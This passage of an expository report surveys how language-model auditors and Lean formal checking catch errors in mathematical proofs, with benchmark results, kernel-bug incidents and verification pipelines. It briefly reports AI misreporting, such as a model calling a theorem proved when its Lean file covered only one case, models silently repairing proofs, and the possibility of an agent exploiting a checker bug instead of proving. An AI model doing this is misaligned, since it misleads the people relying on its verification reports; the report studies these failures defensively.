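A searcher can't repair a proof if the auditor rejected it for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* therefore has a second set of scores that count a correct verdict only if the auditor's explanation matches the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with a matching explanation, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had explanations that didn't match. Some of these explanations may describe real errors that the experts overlooked, as experts did in other collections.

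The team combines the share of valid proofs accepted, a, and the share of flawed proofs rejected, r, into a score called balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r).

Balanced F1 is never higher than the ordinary average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, and it falls sharply when either share is low. When explanations count, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of the valid proofs and rejected 35.0% of the flawed ones. The average of the two is 64.4, but its balanced F1 is only 51.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1, 65.1 (78.1% of valid proofs accepted and 55.8% of flawed ones rejected), followed by GPT-5.5 at 64.9. All 11 models were worse at rejecting flawed proofs than at accepting valid ones. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in July 2026, so current auditors may well do better.

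### Missing cases and unproved steps

*Hard2Verify* measures how well auditors locate errors within a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked 42% of the steps wrong under a strict standard, by which a step failed if it relied on an earlier mistake or invoked a result without stating and applying it properly.

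The team tested 29 auditors in October 2025. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of them on three tasks.

| Auditor | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

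Judging the whole solution is the easiest task because an auditor gets full credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it objects to the wrong step. The weakest auditors failed by approving almost every step.

Most auditors were better at finding the first wrong step when they labeled every step in order than when they named the first wrong step directly. Gemini's balanced accuracy on this task rose from 52.5% to 66.1%, and GPT-5's from 70.6% to 76.7%. Labeling every step probably forces an auditor to look at each one. The benefit was less clear for weaker models, many of which had a lower balanced F1 with this method.

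More reasoning also helped. gpt-oss-120b reached a balanced F1 of 74.6 on individual steps at its highest reasoning effort and 61.5 at its lowest. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as an auditor, overlooked errors in two solutions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as the same polynomial and matched their coefficients. This is invalid because different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x and x² are at x = 1. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as a whole number plus a remainder and dealt with odd whole numbers, but left out a case in which the whole number was even. In the first example, at least, the auditor was clearly weaker than the model that wrote the proof, so a stronger auditor might have noticed the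 error.

Newer models have replaced all of these. Better procedures can also raise the same model's scores, as the block method and the OSVerify validator did for gpt-oss-120b on these solutions.

### Auditors that mark too generously

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared auditors' marks with those of human experts in university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses. A team of 48 experts marked the resulting proofs, more than 1,300 in all, on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven auditors marked the same proofs. A mark of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

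| | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because the valid proofs it rejects offset some of the flawed proofs it accepts. It rejected 12.3% of the valid proofs. In 1,000 proofs with the same mix, it would accept about 128 flawed ones and reject about 83 valid ones, so its pass rate would be only 4.5 points too high.

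Both provers and auditors had trouble with discrete mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote acceptable proofs for every differential equations problem but only 27.3% of combinatorics problems. The experts gave GPT-5 Pro an average mark of 0.84 overall and 0.72 in discrete mathematics.

The auditors also marked most generously in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts let solutions skip standard steps there, while the models required them to be written out.

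A weak searcher working in combinatorics is therefore likely to send many flawed proofs to an auditor that is unusually willing to accept them. But the difference between subjects is partly due to the maximum mark of 1. Where the experts' average mark is already 0.95, an auditor's average can't be more than 0.05 higher, while a low expert average leaves room for a much larger gap. The averages don't show that an auditor is worse at spotting a given error in combinatorics than in another subject.

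The experts took marks off for missing assumptions and false premises. One proof had to cover arbitrary graphs but assumed a finite one so that its induction would end. The auditors, however, often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, too weak to explain most of their inflated marks.

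#### Marking without a marking scheme

An auditor checking a new lemma has no reference proof to compare it with. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 435 model-written solutions to competition problems that experts had marked from 0 to 7. The table shows the average gap between each auditor's marks and the experts', depending on what the auditor had in front of it.

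| Auditor | Problem and solution only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 |

Without help, all six auditors in the study marked too high, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. A marking scheme removed most of this bias for the four in the table. Some of the improvement came simply from adopting the experts' conventions, because the experts had used the same schemes to decide how much each part of a solution was worth. Still, an auditor that does well with a marking scheme may be far too lenient without one. DeepSeek-R1 gained very little from a reference solution, so knowing one correct proof evidently didn't help it much to judge another.

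### False lemmas

An auditor can catch a false lemma by finding the bad step in its proof or a counterexample. If it finds neither, it still helps if the searcher doubts the lemma and never claims to have proved it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a collection of false statements taken from recent research papers.

One example concerns the commuting probability of a group, the chance that two randomly chosen elements give the same product in either order. The model must try to prove that some finite group of odd order has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17. It may use local computing tools but not the internet, where it could find the paper that refutes the claim.

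Early versions of the test used altered versions of true results. Since August 2026, it has used only claims that mathematicians proposed in earlier work and a new paper then refuted, such as disproved conjectures. A model extracts the claim from each paper, a second pass independently derives a refutation, and a person reviews the result. These claims are closer than altered results to the false lemmas a searcher might believe, since someone found them plausible enough to propose.

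Every statement is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong. A judge only has to decide whether the model claimed a proof, changed the statement, admitted that it had no complete proof or rejected the statement as false. On the August statements, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, sometimes did.

This is encouraging evidence about the newest models as searchers, but it doesn't measure how well they audit, because nobody gave them a finished proof to check. Since the test contains no true statements, a model that never claimed to have proved anything would look just as reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly not such a model, because it also had the best overall results on the team's benchmarks, which include proofs in Lean.

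### Kinds with less direct evidence

The benchmarks above don't report separate results for slips, circular arguments or invented references, so we can't tell from the published scores how often auditors catch each one.

Slips such as expanding (n − 1)² to n² − 2n − 1 are easy to test for, since at n = 1 the first expression is 0 and the second is −2. But they still get into finished work, such as the three OpenAI manuscripts in which Liu reports a sign error. Less than a day after posting the collection, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

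Circular arguments are a particular danger when an auditor checks lemmas one at a time and takes the others as given. Such an auditor would approve both halves of the argument about √2, because each half is correct if the other is. A dependency graph exposes the loop without any mathematical judgment, but only if it records what each lemma actually uses.

To catch an invented reference, the auditor has to look up the source or prove the cited result itself. A model that relies on memory may accept a plausible theorem that doesn't exist, or reject a real one it has never seen. An auditor that looks up the source has to read the theorem as well as the title, because a real paper may contain a weaker theorem than the proof needs. For example, a proof might cite Gauss for the claim that every positive integer is a sum of three squares, but his theorem excludes some integers, such as 7.

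A proof can be correct in every line but prove the wrong statement, so the auditor has to compare its conclusion with the original problem. *AdvancedMathBench* includes this mistake among its strategy errors, and both auditors missed some errors in that category. Even a proof in Lean can have this problem if the formal statement isn't the intended theorem.

### Planted errors

Another way to test an auditor is to put errors into correct proofs on purpose. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, made 250 pairs of proofs for competition problems stated in Lean. Each pair has one correct proof and one wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 prepared the wrong ones in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

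- It changed one small thing in a correct proof, such as a variable or the assumption that a step uses.
- It added comments to a failed proof that defend the bad reasoning.
- It wrote Python code that might compute the answer but isn't a Lean proof.
- It made a mistake typical of language models, such as applying the wrong rule.
- It wrote a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

Several of these are ways to disguise an error, so they don't correspond to the eight kinds in the first table. Using the wrong assumption comes closest to using a theorem without its conditions.

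When auditors marked each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, giving the correct proof the higher mark in 70.1% of pairs. In a harder version, the auditor saw both proofs together, once in each order, and had to choose the correct one both times. Opus did this in 59.8% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 39.7%, while random guessing would succeed in 25%.

Models trained specifically to write Lean proofs did worst. The best of them scored 24.4% in the harder version, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B only 9.4%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that learning to write correct proofs doesn't teach a model to recognize wrong ones. But scores so far below 25% suggest that the order of the proofs also affects the models' choices, since an auditor that always prefers whichever proof comes first scores zero, however much mathematics it knows.

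Opus may also have had an advantage because it was judging errors it had created itself. Lean rejects the wrong proofs immediately, so no language model is needed to find these errors. The results matter mainly as a warning about proofs written in prose, which have no such check and in which a confident explanation can make a bad step look sound.

### The same inference in and out of context

In long proofs, models often make inferences that they reject when they see them alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports this from tests in formal logic, where a program can check every step. The study compares the inferences in a model's proofs with the same model's judgments about whether those conclusions follow, and summarizes the agreement in an "epistemic stability index". Even some of the best models contradicted themselves a good deal.

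Suppose a model is trying to prove that 4 divides n. It has shown that n is even, and every multiple of 4 is even, so it concludes that 4 divides n. If asked about this inference alone, the model would probably point out that 6 is even but not divisible by 4. In the middle of a proof, the model may accept the inference because it leads to the conclusion the proof needs.

This is a reason to split a proof before auditing it, since a step that looks natural within a persuasive argument may look wrong on its own. It also suggests that a model can catch some of its own errors if it sees them in a different context, so a second model isn't always necessary.

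The tests compare writing an inference with judging it, so they don't show whether an auditor judges a step better when shown only that step than when shown the full proof. Isolating a step is also easy in formal logic, where each inference comes with all its premises, but in ordinary mathematics a step taken out of its proof may lose a definition or assumption it needs.

Splitting a proof also doesn't help find errors that no single piece contains, such as a missing case. Even when GPT-5.5 had the whole proof, more than a fifth of the errors it missed were structural, so an audit needs at least one reading that compares the complete argument with the problem, as well as close checks of the parts.

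### Errors in published mathematics

Auditors have also begun to find errors in mathematics written by people. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a survey of papers on arXiv, where researchers post work without peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and sorted it by severity.

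| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the theorem fails as literally written | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |

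For example, the statement that every positive whole number has a prime factor fails in one edge case, the number 1, which the author obviously didn't mean to include.

Gehrunger thinks the drop is most likely due to authors having already checked their drafts with AI and fixed the errors it found. In the later period, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI. AI may also have written more of the later papers, and models may have a harder time finding errors in AI-written arguments. Some of the improvement would then be an increase in missed errors. The fall in major errors is also based on just two papers, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate, but the rise in papers with no counterexample is much too large to be due to chance.

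The survey could directly find only one of the eight kinds of error, false statements. A true theorem with a flawed proof has no counterexample, so the paper is counted in the top row.

Zeilberger (2026) describes an error of this sort. Google DeepMind had translated one of Zeilberger's papers into Lean, which revealed a faulty step in the proof of a true lemma, along with an easy fix. The referees had missed the error, and Zeilberger suspects they read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma. Language models that silently repair a proof seem to make a similar mistake.

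*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. In some cases, the AI found counterexamples to stated theorems. In one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof misdescribed certain maps, though the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez notes that checking a specific objection can take minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

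Some sets of flagged errors hold up less well. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in highly cited astrophysics papers. An astrophysicist who checked a few of them found that some weren't errors at all. The first on the list disputed a statement that simulations matched observations, but the astrophysicist thought the statement was generous and still supported by the evidence. A mathematical counterexample leaves less room for that kind of disagreement.

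#### Why confirmed flags don't reveal missed errors

Suppose an auditor reads 40 papers and flags five, and all five flags turn out to be right. The result is the same in each of these cases:

| Papers that contain an error | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Checking the auditor's flags shows how far to trust its objections, but it shows nothing about the other 35 papers, because nobody has looked for errors that the auditor didn't report. Castillo-Ramirez makes the same point about the experiment's unflagged papers. An auditor that reports only the most obvious errors can even have a larger share of its flags confirmed while missing more errors.

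Counting missed errors requires papers whose errors are already known. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses corrected arXiv papers, and even the better method missed roughly 40% of the errors in them.

This kind of test has the opposite weakness, because it counts any objection that the authors never mentioned as a false alarm, although the objection may point to a real error that nobody had noticed. The true number of false alarms could therefore be lower than reported. The 40% could also be too low for errors in general, because the collection contains only errors that somebody had managed to find.

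## Checking the proof by machine in Lean

When an auditor reads a proof, someone has to decide how far to trust its opinion. A formal check replaces that opinion with a calculation by Lean's kernel.

In Lean, the earlier lemma about primes and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem prime_lemma (p n : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p ∣ n ^ 2) : p ∣ n :=
  hp.dvd_of_dvd_pow h
```

The brackets contain the assumptions that p and n are natural numbers, p is prime, and p divides n². The conclusion, that p divides n, comes after the last colon on the first line. The second line is the proof, which applies a result from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If a searcher deleted the assumption that p is prime, this proof would no longer compile, and no other proof could replace it, because 12 divides 6² but not 6.

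A confident explanation doesn't affect the kernel's verdict, and the same kernel gives the same verdict every time. But people still have to trust what surrounds the kernel. According to Lean's reference manual, acceptance is meaningful if the formal statement matches the intended one, whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest and ran the same check, and nobody has used an unsound axiom (an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof). The kernel itself also has to work correctly.

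### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard organized his November 2026 post on Xena around four questions to ask before believing a theorem because "Lean checked it". These questions matter most when AI wrote the code.

#### Does the statement match?

Buzzard's example is a Lean statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile.

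Someone would notice this mistake when trying to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. If the statement covered only positive numbers and exponents divisible by 4, for instance, Fermat's argument for fourth powers would prove it, and the kernel would accept the proof.

Even understanding a formal statement can take a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof makes it unlikely that the statement is accidentally false, but the statement could still be too weak.

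OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so a reader who assumed it did would be at fault.

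The same gap can appear on a small scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the website had described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

#### Does the code compile?

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Buzzard compiled the proof on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

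#### Does it prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it states. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it compiles with a warning. A model could also declare the hard part of a theorem as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, including the axiom of choice.

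A program called Comparator automates this check. A person first writes a trusted "challenge" file, which contains the theorem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly those statements and uses only permitted axioms. The settings on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, permit the three standard axioms. As long as the searcher can't edit the challenge file, it can't make the problem easier without being noticed. Lean's manual recommends this approach for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and work by AI that may not be trustworthy.

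#### Could it depend on a kernel bug?

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number n eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and replaced with 3n + 1 when odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that the Lean kernel accepted because of a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

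The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. The disproof exploited both that bug and the missing check in Lean's kernel.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critique of Lean's design, Paulson (2026) doubted the value of independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. The model was deliberately searching for bugs, so these results don't show that a second kernel has ever stopped anyone from accepting a false theorem. But they suggest that separately written kernels tend to fail in different places,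 which is why a second check is useful.

Problems can also occur outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) demonstrated a bug in another part of Lean that made a nonsensical proof look checked. The bug has since been fixed.

Another safeguard is a kernel that has been proved consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes supervising Claude as it wrote one such kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one.

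This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to help prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on that kernel.

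Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But an agent might do so unprompted if exploiting a bug were easier than finding a proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a worked case

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Alpöge and Claude's proof also covers a generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read closely.

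*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a Claude Code check of the published files finished on November 21, the day after the announcement.

| Question | What Rubinstein checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | The five final theorems, compared with the hypotheses in ordinary mathematics | They say what they should |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files | All compiled |
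| Does it prove the statement? | The axioms behind the five theorems, and a scan of every file for unproved assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Could it depend on a kernel bug? | A replay of every file through Lean's kernel, and a second check by nanoda | Both accepted the proof |

Only the first row needs mathematical judgment, and only about five statements rather than 17 million lines. The replay in the last row runs the compiled results through the kernel again, in case something bypassed the kernel during compilation. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the five theorems depend.

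Breitner says people checking the proof also used the con-leche kernel. Rubinstein reports that con-leche and five other kernels accepted a shortened version of the proof on November 26. Several other people, including Sutherland, ran their own checks. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the same calculation, whereas a second audit of a prose proof gives a second opinion.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't make it easy to see why. With help from AI, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

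### When Lean checks a different proof

A theorem can pass all of these tests while its written proof is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The bad proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. But at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

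They gave the bad proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This is silent repair again, and the kernel couldn't detect it because the kernel received only the repaired version.

A common way of translating proofs into Lean encourages the model to depart from the written proof. The model revises its Lean code until it compiles, and any valid proof of the theorem ends the process. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

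Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI proved that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time, and released a written paper with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the solution, but the corresponding Lean result requires five more. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments and reach different bounds.

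The Lean version of the lemma needs a fifth derivative, which makes it weaker than the paper's, so Lean has not confirmed the lemma as the paper states it. The Lean proof still establishes the final theorem without the stronger lemma. Bastounis and colleagues say that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they do not claim that it is wrong.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. That result concerns the worst case, so it is little evidence of how often models mistranslate an ordinary lemma.

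The Lean proof can differ from the original if later work uses only the lemma's statement. But if other lemmas will reuse the searcher's method, the Lean proof has to follow the original argument step by step.

### Auditing the translation

She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe a system that requires this. It checks papers in statistics and divides the work by strength: the cheaper model, Claude Sonnet, does most of the writing, and the stronger one, Claude Opus, does the reviewing. Each result goes through these stages:

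1. Sonnet writes the statement in Lean, along with a separate unproved claim for each step of the paper's proof.
2. Opus acts as a "gate" and compares the draft with the paper, including its assumptions, constants and the order of "for every" and "there exists". If the draft passes, the system records a fingerprint of each declaration, a code that reveals any later change.
3. Sonnet proves the steps by the paper's route, and Opus takes over if Sonnet gets stuck. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the prover has to leave a gap instead of finding another argument.
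4. Opus, as the final auditor, recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints and runs a script that looks for `sorry`, extra axioms and undeclared assumptions.

If a step appears to be wrong, another Opus agent looks for a counterexample, and a further agent reviews its ruling. One demonstration used a note containing the lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x. The note's proof relied on x and x − 1 always having the same sign, and the prover stopped at that step. The next agent then proved in Lean that the lemma fails at x = 1/2, where x² is 1/4.

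The gate is meant to catch statements that are too easy to prove. One test paper claimed that a single constant C makes a certain variance at most C/n for every n. If the Lean statement let C depend on n, it would be trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. In this case, Sonnet correctly fixed C before n. For another paper, the gate rejected a draft that included a false assumption. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the main theorem would have been meaningless.

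The system gives each result one of four verdicts: verified, verified under stated conditions, issue recorded, or unfinished. A cited theorem that nobody has proved in Lean becomes a named condition, so the verdict shows exactly what the proof assumes.

She and Wang tested KAPPA on earlier versions of three published papers whose authors had since corrected them. They compared it with Claude Opus working alone, both with Lean and without any tools.

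| Of 23 results | KAPPA | Opus with Lean | Opus without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Proved in Lean as stated in the paper, without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdict with a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

All three methods found the published errors, so KAPPA's main advantage was the evidence for its verdicts. For example, Opus working alone with Lean reported one theorem as proved when its Lean file covered only one of two cases, and its summary didn't say so.

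One of the published errors was a claim that the average of a certain statistic never exceeds 1, whatever rule decides when to stop collecting data. KAPPA found a counterexample using a fair coin. Under one stopping rule, the statistic is 3/2 for one outcome and 1 for the other, so its average is 5/4.

KAPPA also reported nine problems that the corrections did not mention, and She and Wang confirmed all of them by hand. But they chose the papers knowing what the errors were, and two of the corrections were public before the models' training data ended. They also ran each paper only once, so we can't infer from the perfect score how often KAPPA would fail on other papers.

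Tests of KAPPA also give some evidence about dividing the work between two models. An earlier version used the stronger model for every role and cost an average of $68 to check a test paper with three results. A redesigned version with a cheaper writer reached the same verdicts for about $16. The cheaper writer explains only part of the saving. Shorter instructions and more automation also cut the cost of the reviewing roles, which still used the stronger model, by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7.

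A reviewer can't always work out what a statement was supposed to mean, so *PaperFormalizer* (2026) involves the authors whose paper it formalizes. GPT-6.1 Sol does most of the work, and Claude Opus plans the Lean code and provides a second review. The system asks the authors about statements that the text leaves unclear, and it needs their approval to substantially change a main result. At the end, it links each Lean statement to the original so that the authors can confirm that the two agree.

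The team tried this on three of its own papers. In one, 5 of the 7 results needed revision, and in another, 15 of 29 did. For one formula, the reviewer constructed an example where the formula gives 3/2 but the correct value is 3/4. After the revisions, Lean accepted proofs of all 7 results in the first of these papers. The system also had to spell out 94 interpretations that this paper had left implicit, such as whether a condition applied to every value of a variable. A pipeline that checks a searcher's lemmas has no human author to ask, so the searcher needs to record such details when it hands over its work.

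### Formal proof search on open problems

Lean can also check new proofs as a search produces them. In the largest such test on open problems described in this report, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that these were all the Erdős problems whose statements were then available in a public Lean collection. The system resolved nine, or about 2.5%, though newer models may solve more. A simpler system, which alternated between a model writing proofs and Lean checking them, could also resolve those nine but cost more on the hardest problems, according to *Eureka* (2026).

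The low success rate matters less than it would with written proofs, because Lean rejects the failures automatically. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a separate DeepMind search that produced written solutions to Erdős problems. Reviewers had to mark 200 of them to find the 13 (6.5%) that were correct in a meaningful sense.

A failed search leaves a conjecture undecided, and a search can fail for purely technical reasons. *h1* (2026) describes another Lean prover whose attempts at one Erdős problem all ran into Lean's time limits.

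### What formal checking costs

Formal proofs used to take years of expert work. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

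Short problems are now cheap to prove in Lean. *Eureka*, a public service for writing Lean proofs, spent an average of 17 cents per problem on a set of university competition problems, including failed attempts. Including failures gives a fairer figure than the cost of successful attempts alone, which *h1* reports to allow comparison with AlphaProof Nexus. If each attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, the successful attempt costs $10, but finding it costs about $100.

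Research papers cost more to check because their results need more preparation. KAPPA's first checks cost between $10 and $65 per paper and took one to three hours. *LeanMarathon*'s formalization of one Erdős paper contains 111 results and took 8,513 lines of Lean, or about 77 lines per result. Some Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method for checking proofs with external kernels does not scale to that size.

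A short lemma with an exact statement and familiar definitions is a good candidate for a formal check, especially if many later results will depend on it. A conditional result can also work well, since its unproved assumption can be stated as a named hypothesis in Lean.

Lean is less suitable for a lemma that the searcher may soon change or abandon. Rechecking a corrected paper with KAPPA cost between 23% and 86% as much as the first check, depending on how much had changed. An ordinary auditor can first look for counterexamples and obvious gaps, so that only lemmas that pass are checked formally.

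Results in areas that Mathlib doesn't cover well are harder still, because someone has to write and check the missing definitions first. In one of KAPPA's tests, a theorem needed a random process called a Brownian bridge, which Mathlib lacked. The model defined it by its properties, and the kernel accepted a proof that held for every process with those properties. But a person still had to confirm that such a process exists, because otherwise the theorem wouldn't apply to anything.

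Lean's kernel cannot check a rough plan or a pattern in data, because neither comes with a proof. A model can turn the pattern into an exact conjecture and search for a proof, but until it finds one, Lean can confirm only the individual cases.

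## When the auditor corrects or simplifies the proof

Lean's kernel can only accept or reject a proof, but a language model that finds an error can also propose a correction. The corrected proof is a new proof, and nobody has yet audited the part that the auditor wrote.

Correcting an error takes a different skill from finding one. Liu cites research in which models that could not locate an error could often correct it when given its location. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) also treats these as separate tasks. Given a Lean proof that fails to compile, a model must write a corrected proof and, separately, explain what went wrong.

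Some systems forbid the auditor to correct anything. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, instruct their verifier to report every problem but not to fix errors or fill gaps. Lin and colleagues let their verifier run code to test a claim, but never to repair the proof. Such rules discourage the auditor from fixing errors without reporting them, and keep it independent. If the auditor is the strongest available model, no stronger model can check its corrections. If the searcher makes the corrections, the auditor can check them, but a weak searcher may not be able to repair the proof.

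### Kinds of correction

| Correction | Example | Does the lemma's statement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a slip | Change n² − 2n − 1 to n² − 2n + 1 in the expansion of (n − 1)² | Usually not |
| Fill a gap | Explain why 6 divides n if 2 and 3 both do | No |
| Replace the argument | To show that 6 divides n if 36 divides n², use 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 9 | No |
| Add an assumption | To "if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n", add that 8 also divides n² | Yes |
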